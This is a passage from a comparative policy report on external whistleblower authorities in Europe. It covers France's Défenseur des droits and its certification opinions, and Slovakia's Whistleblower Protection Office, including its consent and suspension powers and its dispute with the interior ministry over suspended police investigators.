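| Kept for its own follow-up | – | about 10 admissible federal reports | – | 14 |
| Closed by year end | – | – | 167 | – |
| Allegation confirmed | – | – | – | 180, by all public bodies |

These offices pass on a far smaller share of reports than Ireland's Commissioner, who forwarded 93% in 2025. In Ireland, the recipients remove neighbour disputes and private grievances after the transfer, so the smaller share does not mean that fewer reports lead to an investigation. France's specialist authorities opened about 12 inquiries for every 100 requests in 2025. The German office transferred a case or prompted an internal inquiry about 13 times for every 100 reports. The two measures differ, since a transfer is not yet an inquiry, but they give no sign that reports to a central office lead to inquiries more often.

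With early screening, people whose report falls outside the law can find out sooner and go elsewhere. This is why the Polish Ombudsman wants a rule that offices should tell them so and suggest other remedies. But early screening also risks discarding true information because of the sender's legal status, as screening does in Ireland.

### Experience and trust

Supporters of a central investigator expect it to become good at the work and to win people's confidence. The rising numbers seem to support this, and the German office reads them as a sign of growing trust, but people may simply have learned that these channels exist. Reports have also risen sharply where there is no central investigator. Requests to France's external authorities more than doubled in 2025. Denmark's Data Protection Agency, which runs a national scheme that refers serious reports to other authorities, received 282 reports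 that year, 51% more than in 2024, according to GRIP's *Denmark's National Whistleblower Scheme sees record number of reports during 2025*.

The growing share of anonymous reports in Germany also complicates the claim. People trust the office enough to write to it, but most don't want to reveal their name to the office or to anyone who might later see the file. In Kölbel's sample, 64% of reports from companies were anonymous, compared with 43% of those from the public sector.

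Anonymous reports can be useful. The Polish Ombudsman accepts them and says they often contain important information. Many other Polish bodies refuse them for fear of trivial or malicious claims, but the Ombudsman says this fear has proved unfounded. The Belgian Ombudsman rejects most of the anonymous reports it receives. The two ombudsmen apply different laws, so their experience is hard to compare, but any office that wants to use anonymous reports seems to need at least a two-way channel with the senders.

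Independence also affects trust. At the Spanish hearing, a member of the far-right party Vox asked who would dare to report the justice minister to an authority that the minister's own department had financed and helped to set up. Villoria answered that he appoints the staff himself and had received no instructions from the ministry. He conceded that the authority would have to draw up its own budget to be fully independent.

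These offices gain much more experience in some tasks than in others. German case officers have handled thousands of reports and know how to remove identifying details, question a frightened person and choose a recipient, but they have had much less practice in investigating. Their cases are also mostly modest. Staff rated only 13 of the 272 reports in Kölbel's sample as highly important beyond the person reporting. In interviews, they also said that they had not yet seen reports of serious crime and that the more important cases often concerned repeated breaches of working-time or data protection rules. Belgium's Integrity Centre receives about ten admissible reports on federal bodies a year, so it will take a long time to gain experience from whistleblower cases alone.

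### Technical knowledge and powers

One objection to central investigators is that they know too little about each field and cannot make anyone comply. These four states largely accepted that objection in how they designed their systems. Germany left finance and competition to their regulators, Belgium's Ombudsman forwards all admissible reports about companies, and the Polish office keeps a report only when no other authority is competent to handle it. Spain's authority can fine an employer for retaliation but can only recommend action on the reported wrongdoing.

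Technical reports are also rare, so general staff get little chance to learn from them and an office has little reason to employ an engineer. Of the 222 reports that the Polish Ombudsman (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich) accepted, two concerned product safety and one concerned the security of networks and IT systems, according to its breakdown by subject, *Lista zgłoszenia zewnętrze 2025* (2026).

A specialist body does not always investigate more of the reports it receives. Poland's data protection office received 302 reports, more than any other public body, and opened 46 inquiries. The sanitary inspectorate in Wrocław received 43 and opened 43. The difference may reflect how each body counts, or how many reports to the data protection office concern matters that are not breaches. Expertise also helps only if whistleblowers know where to find it, so a central office is most useful to people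 in fields where the responsible authority is less visible. Before Germany's central office existed, BaFin received more than 1,000 reports a year and the Bundeskartellamt several hundred, but Kölbel notes that the channels of several other authorities were hardly used.

The objection is weakest for misconduct inside government. No sector regulator checks a ministry's appointments for favouritism, and the people best able to judge it may be the ones responsible. An ombudsman with access to files can investigate such a case without much technical knowledge. But the ombudsman cannot force a ministry to act, and so depends on parliament or the press to take up its recommendations.

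For breaches that need an inspector or a laboratory, the German practice of keeping the file open after transferring a case seems the most useful thing a central office can do. The regulator supplies the knowledge and the power to punish, while the office protects the whistleblower's identity, passes on questions and notices if nothing happens. This takes more staff than forwarding alone, because someone must follow each case for as long as the regulator needs. It also works only if regulators reply. In 2024 the German office heard of an investigation in fewer than half of the cases it had sent to prosecutors, and its annual report does not record whether the rest were closed, still under review or never answered.

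## Certifying that someone is a whistleblower: France's Défenseur des droits

France's Défenseur des droits forwards misdirected reports to the right authority and, since 2022, has also been able to give people a written opinion on whether they meet the legal definition of a whistleblower. French officials call this certification, and no other French authority offers it. It lets people ask about their status earlier than in most EU states, where a whistleblower who suffers retaliation learns whether the law protects them only when a court decides, often years after the report.

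### From request to opinion

The organic law of 21 March 2022, as published in the Journal officiel, lets anyone ask the Défenseur des droits whether they qualify as a whistleblower. The Défenseur must answer within six months of receiving the request. Applicants need not have faced retaliation or threats, but they must already have made their report. Certification therefore comes too late to help someone decide whether to report, though they can apply immediately once they have reported.

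Applicants don't have to be workers, because French law also protects people who learned of wrongdoing outside work, if they have personal knowledge of the facts. The Défenseur des droits has certified a farmer who reported water pollution from pesticides. It also certified a care home resident's son who reported the ill-treatment of residents several times and then went to the press.

The Défenseur starts by checking the documents the applicant sends against two articles of France's 2016 whistleblowing law. Under Article 6, the applicant must be an individual, not an association or company, and must have acted in good faith and without direct payment. The report must concern a criminal offence, a breach of the law, an attempt to conceal one, or a threat or harm to the public interest. An inefficient division of tasks within a company isn't normally serious enough. Information doesn't qualify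 if it is covered by national defence, medical or lawyer-client secrecy, or by the secrecy of court deliberations or judicial investigations.

Under Article 8, the applicant must have reported to the employer, an external authority or the judicial authorities, or have met the stricter conditions for going public. According to a summary by the Défenseur des droits (2023), the institution also checks whether confidentiality was respected. Someone who reported under a sector-specific scheme can instead ask for an opinion on that scheme's conditions.

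The Défenseur normally sends its first analysis to the employer and invites comments. It skips this step if contact could provoke retaliation or interfere with the handling of the report, for example when an employee has reported to a regulator and the employer doesn't know. The Défenseur contacts the employer only with the applicant's agreement, and the opinion states whether the employer had a chance to comment.

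The final document explains whether the report met the legal conditions and whether its author can therefore claim the protections of the 2016 law. It does not cover whether a dismissal, transfer or bad appraisal was retaliation, which allows the Défenseur to answer faster.

### What the opinion is worth in law

Certification binds neither the employer nor a court. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, also advises on draft legislation. Before Parliament passed the law, its opinion, *Avis sur une proposition de loi organique* (2021), explained that a whistleblower could show the certificate to authorities and courts, and that a judge would weigh it with the other evidence. The Conseil constitutionnel (2022) then upheld the new power to certify whistleblowers.

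The law protects anyone who meets the definition as soon as they report, with or without a certificate, so certification does not create a new legal status either. In October 2025 the Paris administrative court of appeal held that no text requires an express decision recognising a person as a whistleblower.

The opinion helps a whistleblower present facts suggesting that they made a lawful report, which they must do before the burden of proof shifts and a French employer has to justify its decision. Someone who loses their job after obtaining an opinion can take it straight to a judge who hears urgent applications, although the judge may still disagree with it.

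Courts sometimes define a whistleblower more narrowly than the Défenseur does. The Défenseur considers that compliance officers can qualify if they report wrongdoing they could not correct through their own work. Two employment lawyers, writing on Lexplicite, describe stricter rulings by the Paris Court of Appeal. The court held that a group tax director who warned his employer about a possible tax fraud had only done his job, and it reasoned similarly about a security manager whose duties included handling alerts. These views are compatible if the person took the matter beyond their normal duties, for instance by writing to a regulator. A compliance officer who only warned their own managers would be unwise to rely heavily on a certificate.

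### How people have used it

The clearest success involved a public employee who reported racist remarks that colleagues had made in a messaging group. Some colleagues then turned on him. He showed his employer the certificate and obtained a transfer to another department without going to court. The transfer was a modest remedy, since he was the one who had to move, but he wanted it, and it probably ended the attacks sooner than a lawsuit would have.

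In 2023, several private-sector employees who had reported suspected misuse of public funds to the financial crime prosecutor applied to the Défenseur des droits for certificates. Some expected retaliation at any moment. Early in 2024, they were able to present the certificates to a labour court judge in urgent proceedings.

The consultation itself can also affect employers. After reading the Défenseur's first analysis, several told it that they would pay particular attention to the whistleblower's situation. Even if this reply is only polite, an employer that has written it will find it harder to claim later that it did not know about the report.

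The best-known court example concerns a police officer who reported colleagues' misconduct to the police inspectorate. His superiors punished him three times, accusing him first of being slow to send a report they had asked for, then of speaking to a parliamentary committee without telling them, and finally of talking to the press. Administrative judges annulled all three penalties. In its October 2025 ruling, the Paris administrative court of appeal noted that the Défenseur had recognised him as a whistleblower in 2022. The legal officer who advised the court suggested that the penalties together could amount to "administrative harassment". An appeal to the Conseil d'État was pending when the Défenseur published its report in 2026.

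A Paris labour court also adopted the Défenseur's reasoning, and stressed that it was an "institution of the Republic" with the task of examining such reports. The case was that of the hospital department head who won more than €1 million. (The Défenseur's text places that award in 2025, but its notes date the judgment to 10 December 2024.)

Neither ruling shows what effect a certificate has on its own, because in both cases the Défenseur had also submitted a full legal analysis to the court, covering the person's status and the alleged retaliation. The judges may have found that analysis persuasive, or reached the same view from the evidence.

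### When retaliation has already begun

Certification is less useful to someone whose employer has already acted against them, because the dispute will then be mostly about the employer's reasons. The Défenseur usually handles these cases with the older powers it also uses against discrimination.

| Tool | What the Défenseur considers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Whether the person meets the legal definition | Non-binding opinion |
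| Inquiry | Whether the person qualifies and whether the employer retaliated | Power to demand documents and explanations |
| Recommendation | What the employer should do to repair the harm | Non-binding |
| Observations to a court | How the law applies to the report and the retaliation | The court decides |

In an inquiry, the Défenseur can formally demand documents, hold hearings and carry out on-site checks. Hearings have helped in complicated cases, such as those involving several employers or a department that was already working badly before anyone reported. Sometimes the Défenseur tells a person that they are a whistleblower but that their employer had objective reasons for the measure they complain about, whereas a certificate would have confirmed only that they are a whistleblower.

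An employer may follow the Défenseur's recommendation without a lawsuit. A teacher reported possible offences against a pupil, and his administration responded with a letter reminding him of his professional duties. The Défenseur considered the letter retaliation, and the administration withdrew it. Years later, his personnel file still contained papers about the report, which any personnel manager could read, and the administration removed those too.

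If the employer refuses, the Défenseur can submit observations to the court hearing the whistleblower's case. One such case involved the psychiatrist Mathieu Bellahsen, who told the inspector of places of detention how his hospital was locking up patients during the first Covid lockdown. The hospital removed him as head of his unit. On 13 February 2025 the administrative court in Cergy-Pontoise annulled that decision as a disguised disciplinary penalty. The judgment relied partly on the Défenseur's recognition of him as a whistleblower, according to the health news agency APM (2025). The hospital appealed (Coq-Chodorge, 2025, *Lanceur d'alerte mis à l'écart pendant le covid, un psychiatre est réhabilité*).

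Observations have also helped people obtain remedies beyond the annulment of a penalty. In December 2024 the Paris administrative court of appeal cited the Défenseur's findings when it overturned a refusal to give a public accountant "functional protection", the support a public employer owes staff who are attacked because of their work. In December 2025 a labour court in Bobigny awarded €5,000 to an employee whose company had revealed his identity. He had written to its confidential whistleblowing mailbox, and the same day the legal director emailed the employee's manager about it, with the employee's name in the subject line. The Défenseur knows of no earlier labour court award for this kind of breach.

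The Défenseur chooses which judgments to describe and does not say how often courts reject its analysis, so the victories it lists can't show how much its support improves a whistleblower's chances. A whistleblower who wins in court may still not be protected. After a senior official reported a mayor to the judicial authorities, a judge ordered the mayor to give the official his job back while the case continued, but the mayor announced that he would not. A non-binding opinion is unlikely to restrain an elected official who is willing to defy a court order.

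### Caseload, delays and refusals

The Défenseur received 71 complaints from whistleblowers in 2017, 61 in 2020, 134 in 2022, 306 in 2023, 519 in 2024 and 929 in 2025. Most were for something other than certification, such as protection or directions to the right authority. The 306 complaints in 2023 contained 394 requests, of which about 43% were for help against retaliation and a fifth, nearly 80, were for certification.

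Certification has not grown with the rest of the caseload. The institution issued 40 certification opinions in 2024 (Défenseur des droits, *Rapport annuel d'activité 2024*, 2025) and 31 in 2025 (Défenseur des droits, 2026). That is one for every 13 complaints in 2024 and one for every 30 in 2025.

There are several possible reasons. More people may be seeking help after retaliation has begun, when certification is of little use to them. More may not meet the definition of a whistleblower. Or staff may be falling behind, so that opinions on the latest complaints aren't ready yet. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but anyone planning a similar service should not assume that more complaints will lead to more certificates.

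There is little information on how long certification takes. The Défenseur des droits said that it generally met the six-month limit in 2023, though even six months is a long wait for someone who expects to lose their job soon. In its later account of certification, covering 2024 and 2025, it describes the procedure as quicker than its other forms of help but gives no average time. Complaints tripled between 2023 and 2025, so its 2023 statement is a weak guide to current waiting times.

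Refusals are harder still to count. The Défenseur says it gives 30 to 40 favourable opinions on status alone each year. That is close to the total number of formal certification decisions, so it may mostly send refusals in some other form, such as a letter. It received nearly 80 requests in 2023, about twice the number of favourable opinions. The difference does not give a refusal rate, because it may include withdrawn requests, pending requests and people who needed help against retaliation instead.

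The reasons for refusal are much clearer. The most common is that the person reported only their own situation as a victim. The Défenseur refused to certify a father who reported violence against his son in a sports federation, because he was acting only for a relative. It also refused an official who complained about a breach of medical secrecy in the handling of his own file and only supposed that colleagues had suffered the same. But it certified a woman who reported a colleague's sexual misconduct, because she mentioned other victims and wanted the company to protect all its female employees.

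Other applicants fail because of how they reported. One official posted a comment about an offence on his administration's intranet, where many people could read it, without first reporting to anyone able to investigate. The Défenseur treated this as a premature public disclosure. It also refuses to certify people who make accusations without any evidence and seem mainly to want to harm someone.

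The refusals based on motive are more debatable. One employee threatened to report his employer to an external authority unless it improved a settlement offer, and did report it when the talks failed. The Défenseur refused to certify him because he seemed to care mostly about the money. But protection under the Directive does not depend on motive. If the employee's information was true, a court might well protect him despite the threat.

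### Eight years of litigation despite recognition

The Défenseur gave several forms of support to the hospital doctor whose 22 sets of proceedings cost him €140,000. The national medical council sanctioned the colleague he had reported, but the hospital still kept the doctor away from work, arguing that his relations with colleagues had become so bad that his presence disrupted the department.

The Défenseur recognised him as a whistleblower, sent recommendations to the hospital and submitted observations to the courts five times. He still failed to get the measures annulled at first instance. In November 2025 the Conseil d'État partly overturned the decisions he was challenging and sent the dispute back to an appeal court, so the case is still open eight years after his report.

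Part of the trouble was that, until September 2022, no statute explicitly protected hospital doctors from retaliation for whistleblowing, because the general rules for civil servants did not apply to them. The Conseil d'État ruled that a hospital could not discipline a doctor merely for a disinterested report made in good faith, even if the report predated the statutory protection. A doctor who reports today should not have to argue over whether hospital doctors are protected.

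Any employer can still use the hospital's other argument: reports often damage relations at work, and removing the whistleblower restores calm. Certification does not defeat this argument, because the employer can accept that the person is a whistleblower and still claim a separate reason for moving them. The Défenseur wants courts to accept a forced transfer only if the public employer proves that no other measure was possible. It borrows this test from case law on workplace harassment, and in one case it found retaliation because the employer had not tried mediation first. If courts adopted the test generally, it would probably help people like this doctor more than an earlier certificate would have. The Défenseur also cannot suspend a dismissal, as the Slovak office can, or pay anyone's legal costs.

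### Whether to apply

Someone who has reported through a proper channel and still has their job has fairly strong reasons to apply. With a favourable opinion, they know that the Défenseur des droits considers them a whistleblower, and their employer may be more careful. If the employer retaliates anyway, the whistleblower already has a reasoned document from a constitutional body to show a judge.

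A refusal does limited legal damage because, like a favourable opinion, it doesn't bind a court. The Défenseur also never publishes certification opinions. Many people refused because they were victims of what they reported can still be protected. Since 2022, employees who report discrimination or harassment against themselves have had the same safeguards against retaliation as whistleblowers.

The practical damage could be greater. An employer that took part in the procedure knows that the employee applied, and may have seen an analysis that raised doubts. If the case later goes to court, the employer can repeat the objections it made to the Défenseur and ask why the employee has no certificate. An employee who is refused a certificate may also drop a claim that a court would have accepted. Nobody has published evidence on how often either happens.

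Applicants can reduce the risk by asking the Défenseur not to contact the employer, if they can explain why contact would be dangerous. The opinion will then be based on one side's documents, and a judge may find it less convincing. The case for this request is strongest when the employer does not yet know about the report, because a certificate would rarely be worth losing that secrecy. When the employer already knows, consultation adds much less risk for the applicant and makes a favourable opinion more persuasive.

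The Défenseur could also reduce the risk to applicants in doubtful cases by showing them its provisional view and letting them withdraw before it writes to the employer. The organic law neither requires nor forbids this. If the Défenseur published the number of refusals each year, with the reasons, people could judge their chances before they apply.

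## Stopping retaliation before it takes effect: Slovakia's office

Slovakia's Whistleblower Protection Office can prevent a dismissal, whereas a French certificate can at most persuade an employer to keep a whistleblower. Employers need the office's consent before dismissing, demoting or moving whistleblowers who hold a protected status. Other whistleblowers can ask the office to suspend a measure their employer has already taken. Both powers come from Act No. 54/2019, *Zákon o ochrane oznamovateľov protispoločenskej činnosti* (2019). Its current text, in force since 24 March 2026, appears in Zbierka zákonov, the official collection of Slovak laws.

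### Who gets protected status

A prosecutor, not the office, grants the status if the report concerns a crime. If it concerns an administrative offence, the authority that punishes that offence decides. People can apply when they report or later, while the proceedings are running.

Protected status is available only to people who report serious wrongdoing, which the Act defines as certain listed crimes, any other crime with a maximum prison sentence above two years, and administrative offences with a maximum fine that is at least €30,000 or is set by a calculation. The report must also be "qualified", meaning that it has helped, or could help, to clarify the offence or to identify or convict the offender. The Directive requires only reasonable belief, so some people it protects cannot get this status.

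A prosecutor who finds the report qualified must grant protection without delay, but the Act sets no deadline in days. Protection begins when the employer receives the prosecutor's notice. Until then, the employer can act against the whistleblower without seeking approval. If the prosecutor refuses protection, the whistleblower has 15 days to ask a superior prosecutor to review the decision, either alone or through the office. The superior then has 15 days to respond.

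The employer also learns from the notice that the employee has made a report. An employee whose employer does not know about the report can instead ask for written confirmation that it was qualified. The confirmation resembles French certification, but a prosecutor issues it, and it does not oblige the employer to seek consent.

### Prior consent

Once protection begins, the employer needs the office's consent for any employment decision that the whistleblower has not agreed to, including transfers, disciplinary penalties and dismissals. The employer does not need consent when it gives employees something they are entitled to, or when the job ends for a reason that does not depend on the employer's judgment. Soldiers have separate rules, and neither the prior consent requirement nor suspension applies to members of the intelligence services.

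The employer must describe the planned measure and explain why it is necessary. The office then hears from the whistleblower. It must decide simple cases without delay and all others within 30 days of receiving the request. It may consent only if the employer proves that the measure has no causal link to the report. Deadlines and probationary periods stop running in the meantime, so an employer with a good reason to dismiss someone doesn't lose the chance to do so by waiting.

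Neither side can appeal within the administration, but the whistleblower can challenge the office's consent in the administrative court. Whistleblowers who have no representative can get legal aid for this.

Protection lasts until three years after the criminal or administrative proceedings finish. It ends earlier if the whistleblower gives it up, leaves the job, or is guilty of false accusation or perjury over the report. The authority that granted it can also end it early by showing that the person did not report in good faith.

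### Suspending a measure already taken

Far more people can apply for suspension. Anyone who reported in good faith is eligible, even if they told only their employer and the wrongdoing was not serious. Relatives and people who helped with the report can also apply.

Whistleblowers have 15 days from learning of a measure taken against them to ask the office to suspend it. The office gives the employer a reasonable time to prove that the measure has no causal link to the report. If the employer fails to prove this, the office must suspend the measure. The suspension begins when the whistleblower receives the office's confirmation and lasts 30 days. If the whistleblower applies to a court for an urgent order within those 30 days, the suspension continues until the court's decision on that application becomes enforceable.

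According to the Whistleblower Protection Office's guidance page, *I'm facing retaliation*, a request for suspension should give the dates of the report and the measure, the name of the body that received the report, and the reasons for suspecting retaliation. Applicants must post a signed request, make it in person at the office, or send it through the government portal with a qualified electronic signature. The page also has an online form for reporting retaliation, but that form does not count as a request for suspension. This warning appears only in Slovak, even on the English version of the page, so a foreign worker could fill in the wrong form and miss the deadline.

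### One dismissal, two routes

Suppose an accountant reports procurement fraud to a prosecutor on 2 March 2026, and her employer decides on 4 May to dismiss her. The table follows her case with and without protected status. The deadlines of 19 May, 3 June and 24 June come from time limits in the Act, each counted from the event before it. The other dates are assumptions.

| Date | With protected status | Without it |
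|---|---|---|
| 2 March | She reports and applies for protection | She reports |
| 16 March | Her employer receives the prosecutor's notice and protection begins | – |
| 4 May | Her employer asks the office for consent | Her employer gives her notice of dismissal |
| 19 May | – | Last day to ask the office for a suspension |
| 25 May | – | She receives the office's confirmation and the suspension begins |
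| 3 June | Last day for the office to decide | – |
| 24 June | – | The suspension ends unless she has applied to a court |

An employer that wants to dismiss a whistleblower with protected status must first apply to the office for consent. She keeps her job and salary while the office decides, and the employer cannot lawfully dismiss her if the office refuses.

Without the status, she must find the office, prepare the request and then go to court within a few weeks of losing her job. Her employer could also have dismissed her with immediate effect. She would then have been out of work for three weeks before the suspension began, because it does not apply retroactively from 4 May. If she misses the deadline of 19 May, she can still sue, but the office can no longer stop the dismissal.

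### Fines

The office can fine both employers and individuals.

| Who | Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Any individual | Threatening or punishing a whistleblower, revealing an identity or obstructing a report | €6,000, or €12,000 for a repeat within two years |
| Employer obliged to run an internal channel | Failing to correct certain faults found in an inspection, or to report on the correction | €30,000 |
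| Employer with fewer than 250 staff that must run an internal channel | Breaking the rules on that channel | €50,000 |
| Employer with 250 staff or more | Breaking the rules on its internal channel | €100,000 |
| Any employer | Acting without the required consent, or threatening or attempting retaliation | €100,000 |

The office can fine an employer only within a year of learning of the breach and within three years of the breach itself. A fine of €100,000 would badly hurt a small company, but a large one might accept it as the price of removing someone who knows too much. It would still face a lawsuit from that person.

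### How many people use the office

About 300 people contacted the Whistleblower Protection Office in its first year for advice or to report something, according to its *Za prvý rok sa na úrad obrátilo 300 ľudí*. Ten criminal proceedings were under way by then. In the third quarter of 2024, the office handled 43 new cases of reported misconduct and received 13 cases of alleged retaliation, about one a week, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Whistleblower Protection Office issues landmark fine, amid rising cases*. These figures measure demand for the office's help, but not how many requests for consent it refused or how many of the people it protected still have their jobs.

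The office can also join a whistleblower's lawsuit. *Účastníctvo Úradu na ochranu oznamovateľov v súdnych konaniach* (Leontiev and Kačaljak, 2026) reports that it did so twice in 2023 and more often in 2024. In one case in Košice, its staff attended every hearing, questioned witnesses and made a closing speech for a woman who had lost her job. Few whistleblowers could afford that much help from a private lawyer. The court found that the woman's employer had dismissed her wrongly.

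In a survey for the office in June 2025, Slovaks ranked protection from dismissal and other retaliation among the strongest reasons to report, just after anonymity. People may not act at work as they say they would in a survey, but protection that starts before a dismissal directly addresses the fear of losing one's job.

### The police officers and the Interior Ministry

The hardest test of prior consent began in autumn 2023, when Matúš Šutaj Eštok became interior minister and suspended a group of police investigators. They had worked for the National Crime Agency on corruption cases involving political nominees, and were facing criminal charges. A special prosecutor had given them protected status. Transparency International Slovakia's *Personnel decisions by the Minister of the Interior*, an interview from November 2023, mentions six suspended officers, led by Ján Čurilla, but the number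 later reached ten.

The office fined the ministry €90,000 in June 2024 for not asking for its consent to the suspensions, and confirmed the fine that October after the ministry appealed. A spokeswoman said the office had not considered whether the suspensions were an act of revenge, but would have done so if the ministry had asked for consent, according to *UOO Reaffirms €90,000 Fine for Interior Ministry Over Police Suspensions* (2024) by the Slovak news agency TASR. In December 2025 the office confirmed a second fine, of €70,000, because the ministry had transferred officers to district police stations without consent, according to TASR's *Whistleblowers Protection Office Confirms €70,000 Fine for Interior Ministry*.

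The minister had been openly hostile to the group. In September 2022, as a member of parliament, he included Čurilla's circle in what he called "the real mafia" (The Slovak Spectator, 2024). But he may have resented the officers because of the people they had investigated, not because of what they had reported. The suspension would be retaliation under the Act only if their reports motivated it, and neither fine establishes the motive.

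#### The ministry's case

The ministry gave its fullest explanation in May 2026, when it suspended one of the investigators, Pavol D., again, this time over new charges of abuse of authority and extortion. It argued that the law on police service requires it to suspend any officer accused of an intentional crime. It said that leaving an accused investigator on duty would damage public trust and put the legality of his investigations at risk. It added that the suspension was temporary and could last at most six months.

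The ministry also relied on a Constitutional Court ruling that, by its account, no provision of the whistleblower law can be read as intended to protect people facing prosecution, as quoted in TASR's *Interior Minister Suspends Police Investigator Pavol D. from Duty* (2026). When the ministry announced a lawsuit over the second fine, it called the decision biased and the office "politicised", according to TASR's *Ministry Files Lawsuit with Administrative Court Concerning Case of €70,000 Fine* (2025).

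The consent procedure already allows for the legitimate concern that an investigator accused of extorting a suspect could go on to question others. If the ministry suspends every accused officer in the same way, that is strong evidence that a suspension is unrelated to a report, and the office would have to consent once the ministry proved this. The ruling, as the ministry quotes it, doesn't remove the ministry's duty to ask for consent. A prosecutor can charge and try a protected whistleblower without the office's consent, because the Act restricts only the employer.

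#### What the courts decided

On 19 November 2025, the Bratislava Administrative Court annulled Pavol D.'s first suspension. His lawyer, Peter Kubina, said in TASR's *Kubina* that the ministry had broken the whistleblower law and the law on police service, and owed his client two years' salary. The minister promised to appeal, but the ministry later withdrew its appeal. Kubina took this as an admission that the suspension was unlawful. The ministry denied that and pointed to the new charges, on which it had based a new order, according to Noviny.sk's *Kubina* (2026). The two sides still disagreed about whether the ministry needed consent.

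On 14 May 2026, the same court annulled the transfer of another officer, Juraj Svítok, from the police inspectorate in Bratislava to a district force in Bánovce nad Bebravou. Kubina said the problem was again the missing consent, according to TASR's *Administrative Court Annuls Interior Ministry's Personnel Order in Svitok's Case*.

The court annulled Čurilla's suspension on 9 October 2026. The ministry argued at the hearing that the minister had not thought consent necessary and that Čurilla was facing prosecution at the time. According to ta3's television news report *Prehra pre ministra vnútra* (2026), the court held that the minister should have asked the office first, and even the prosecutor had proposed annulling the order. This is the clearest answer so far to the ministry's main argument, because the court knew about the charges and still required consent.

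After the ruling, the minister wanted the officers to lose their protected status, saying the reasons for it no longer existed. According to ta3's *Šutaj Eštok po prehre na súde mení taktiku* (2026), he said he had asked the general prosecutor's office to act, but that office had received no such request from him. The Whistleblower Protection Office replied that public calls to remove protection without regard to the legal conditions were unacceptable, as ta3's *ÚOO kritizuje ministra Šutaja Eštoka* (2026) reports. The Act supports this position, because its list of reasons for ending protection does not include an employer's view that the danger has passed.

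Svítok had tried to return to the inspectorate, but its head had sent him home, saying there was no work for him. On 19 October the ministry asked the office to consent to a new post for him and promised to respect the courts' rulings, although it disagreed with them, according to Teraz.sk's *Rezort vnútra žiada ÚOO, aby súhlasil so služobným zaradením Svítoka* (2026). Three years after the first suspensions, the ministry was using the consent procedure it had previously ignored. ta3's *Ján Čurilla sa vracia do práce* (2026) reported that Čurilla was back at work by mid-November.

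### Why three years passed

The wording of the Act may be one reason the officers had to sue. The Act requires consent both for an employer's "legal acts", such as an ordinary notice of dismissal, and for "decisions", such as a minister's personnel order. But the clause that invalidates measures taken without consent refers only to legal acts. A personnel order may therefore remain in force until a court annuls it. Any state that copies this rule should make the clause cover both kinds of measure.

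Courts have also disagreed about whether the office can join cases brought by police officers. Police officers take employment disputes to administrative courts, while most employees use the civil courts. The Act lets the office join a case if one of the "parties to the dispute" is a whistleblower, but that term comes from civil procedure. In November 2024 one panel of the Bratislava Administrative Court let the office join. Four days later, in an identical case, another panel did not, and instead paused the proceedings to ask the EU Court of Justice for guidance. Leontiev and Kačaljak warn that this inconsistency could endanger some whistleblowers' protection.

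TASR's *Sutaj Estok Respects Court's Ruling in Pavol D.'s Case* reports that, according to the minister in November 2025, the courts had turned to a preliminary question in seven of the eight officers' cases and scheduled no hearing. If he meant this question, a power intended to help whistleblowers in court delayed their cases by a year or more. Clearer wording in the Act would have avoided the problem.

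The fines had little force against a ministry. They go into the state budget, which also funds the ministry, so at most €160,000 moved from one part of the state to another, and the minister lost none of his own money. The office can fine an individual, but only up to €6,000 for a first offence, and it would have to show that the person had punished someone because of a report, which is much harder to prove than a missing request for consent.

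### Protection before and after the event

In Ireland and France, no authority can block a dismissal as the Slovak office can. Whistleblowers there must take their case to a tribunal or court after the employer has acted. The reversed burden of proof helps them, but they may already have lost their salary.

In Slovakia, the accountant in the example would know by early June whether she could keep her job, without hiring a lawyer. The French hospital doctor who spent years in litigation had to challenge the hospital's measures after it had imposed them. In Slovakia, if he had protected status, the hospital would have needed the office's consent before imposing each one. It might have obtained consent by proving that his poor relations with colleagues had nothing to do with his report, but that would have been hard if the report had caused the poor relations.

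The Slovak model helps less when the employer defies the law. Čurilla waited about three years for a court to annul his suspension, which is no faster than many people can expect from a system that acts only after retaliation. A private employer risks more than a ministry does, because it pays the fine from its own money and its notice of dismissal is invalid from the start. The model therefore probably works best in ordinary companies, schools and hospitals, and least well against the ministers who have most power over the office. A deadline for courts to rule on measures taken without the office's consent would help, since they need only decide whether the employer asked for it.

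### The employer's right to be heard

The two procedures treat employers differently. In a suspension case, the employer can explain its measure before the office acts, and the office suspends the measure for only 30 days unless the whistleblower goes to court. That seems a modest burden, although the "reasonable time" to respond may be short for an employer that has to find records and witnesses.

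A more serious objection is that the Act does not require the prosecutor to hear the employer before granting protected status. The employer then needs consent for every contested decision about that person, perhaps for many years. An employer that believes the report was malicious can only ask the authority that granted the status to reconsider. According to *Slovak parliament dismantles Whistleblowers Protection Office in another rift with EU* (Sybera, 2025), the law parliament passed in December 2025 to abolish the office would have let employers trigger such a review and let authorities remove protection retroactively. Retroactive removal would have made the status worthless to anyone deciding whether to report. A right for the employer to submit evidence, with protection continuing until the authority decides, would be much easier to defend.

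Employers also worry about tactical reports. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a colleague's fraud to delay the dismissal. Many of these reports fail the prosecutor's test for protected status, which requires information that is useful in a case of serious wrongdoing. A suspension is easier to misuse, because any report in good faith is enough and the Act presumes good faith in cases of doubt.

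If a colleague really did commit fraud, the public benefits from the report even if the employee made it for tactical reasons. The office should ask whether the employer would have dismissed the employee anyway. Written warnings, poor appraisals or a redundancy plan from before the report can show this, and the office must allow the dismissal if they prove it had no link to the report. An employer that never recorded its complaints will struggle to prove this, even if the complaints were justified.

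Urgent cases remain a weakness. A hospital may need to remove a surgeon who has come to work drunk, or a police force may need to remove an investigator accused of extortion, and neither can safely wait up to 30 days for a decision. The office can decide simple cases at once, but the Act sets no shorter deadline for urgent ones and doesn't let the employer act first. In such cases, a state adopting this model could let employers take the whistleblower off duty on full pay while they seek consent, provided they apply within a day or two and the office answers within a week. The employer could then deal with the danger without cutting off the whistleblower's income, and urgency would no longer be an excuse for not seeking consent.

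## Keeping the authority in existence: Slovakia, 2025 to 2026

Slovakia's Whistleblower Protection Office can stop a minister from transferring a police officer. Its *Whistleblowing and Society 2025* (2026) describes the office as an independent state authority, but that independence rests on Act No. 54/2019, an ordinary law that any parliamentary majority can change, even to abolish the office. In December 2025 the governing coalition voted to replace the office. Three months later the coalition repealed the replacement law, which had never taken effect.

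### Three weeks in parliament

In December 2023 the government had already sent parliament a bill with almost the same changes to whistleblower protection and asked for a fast-track procedure. It withdrew the bill in February 2024, saying it would pursue its plans through the ordinary procedure, according to *Stanovisko generálneho prokurátora Slovenskej republiky* (Žilinka, 2026), the prosecutor general's opinion for the Constitutional Court.

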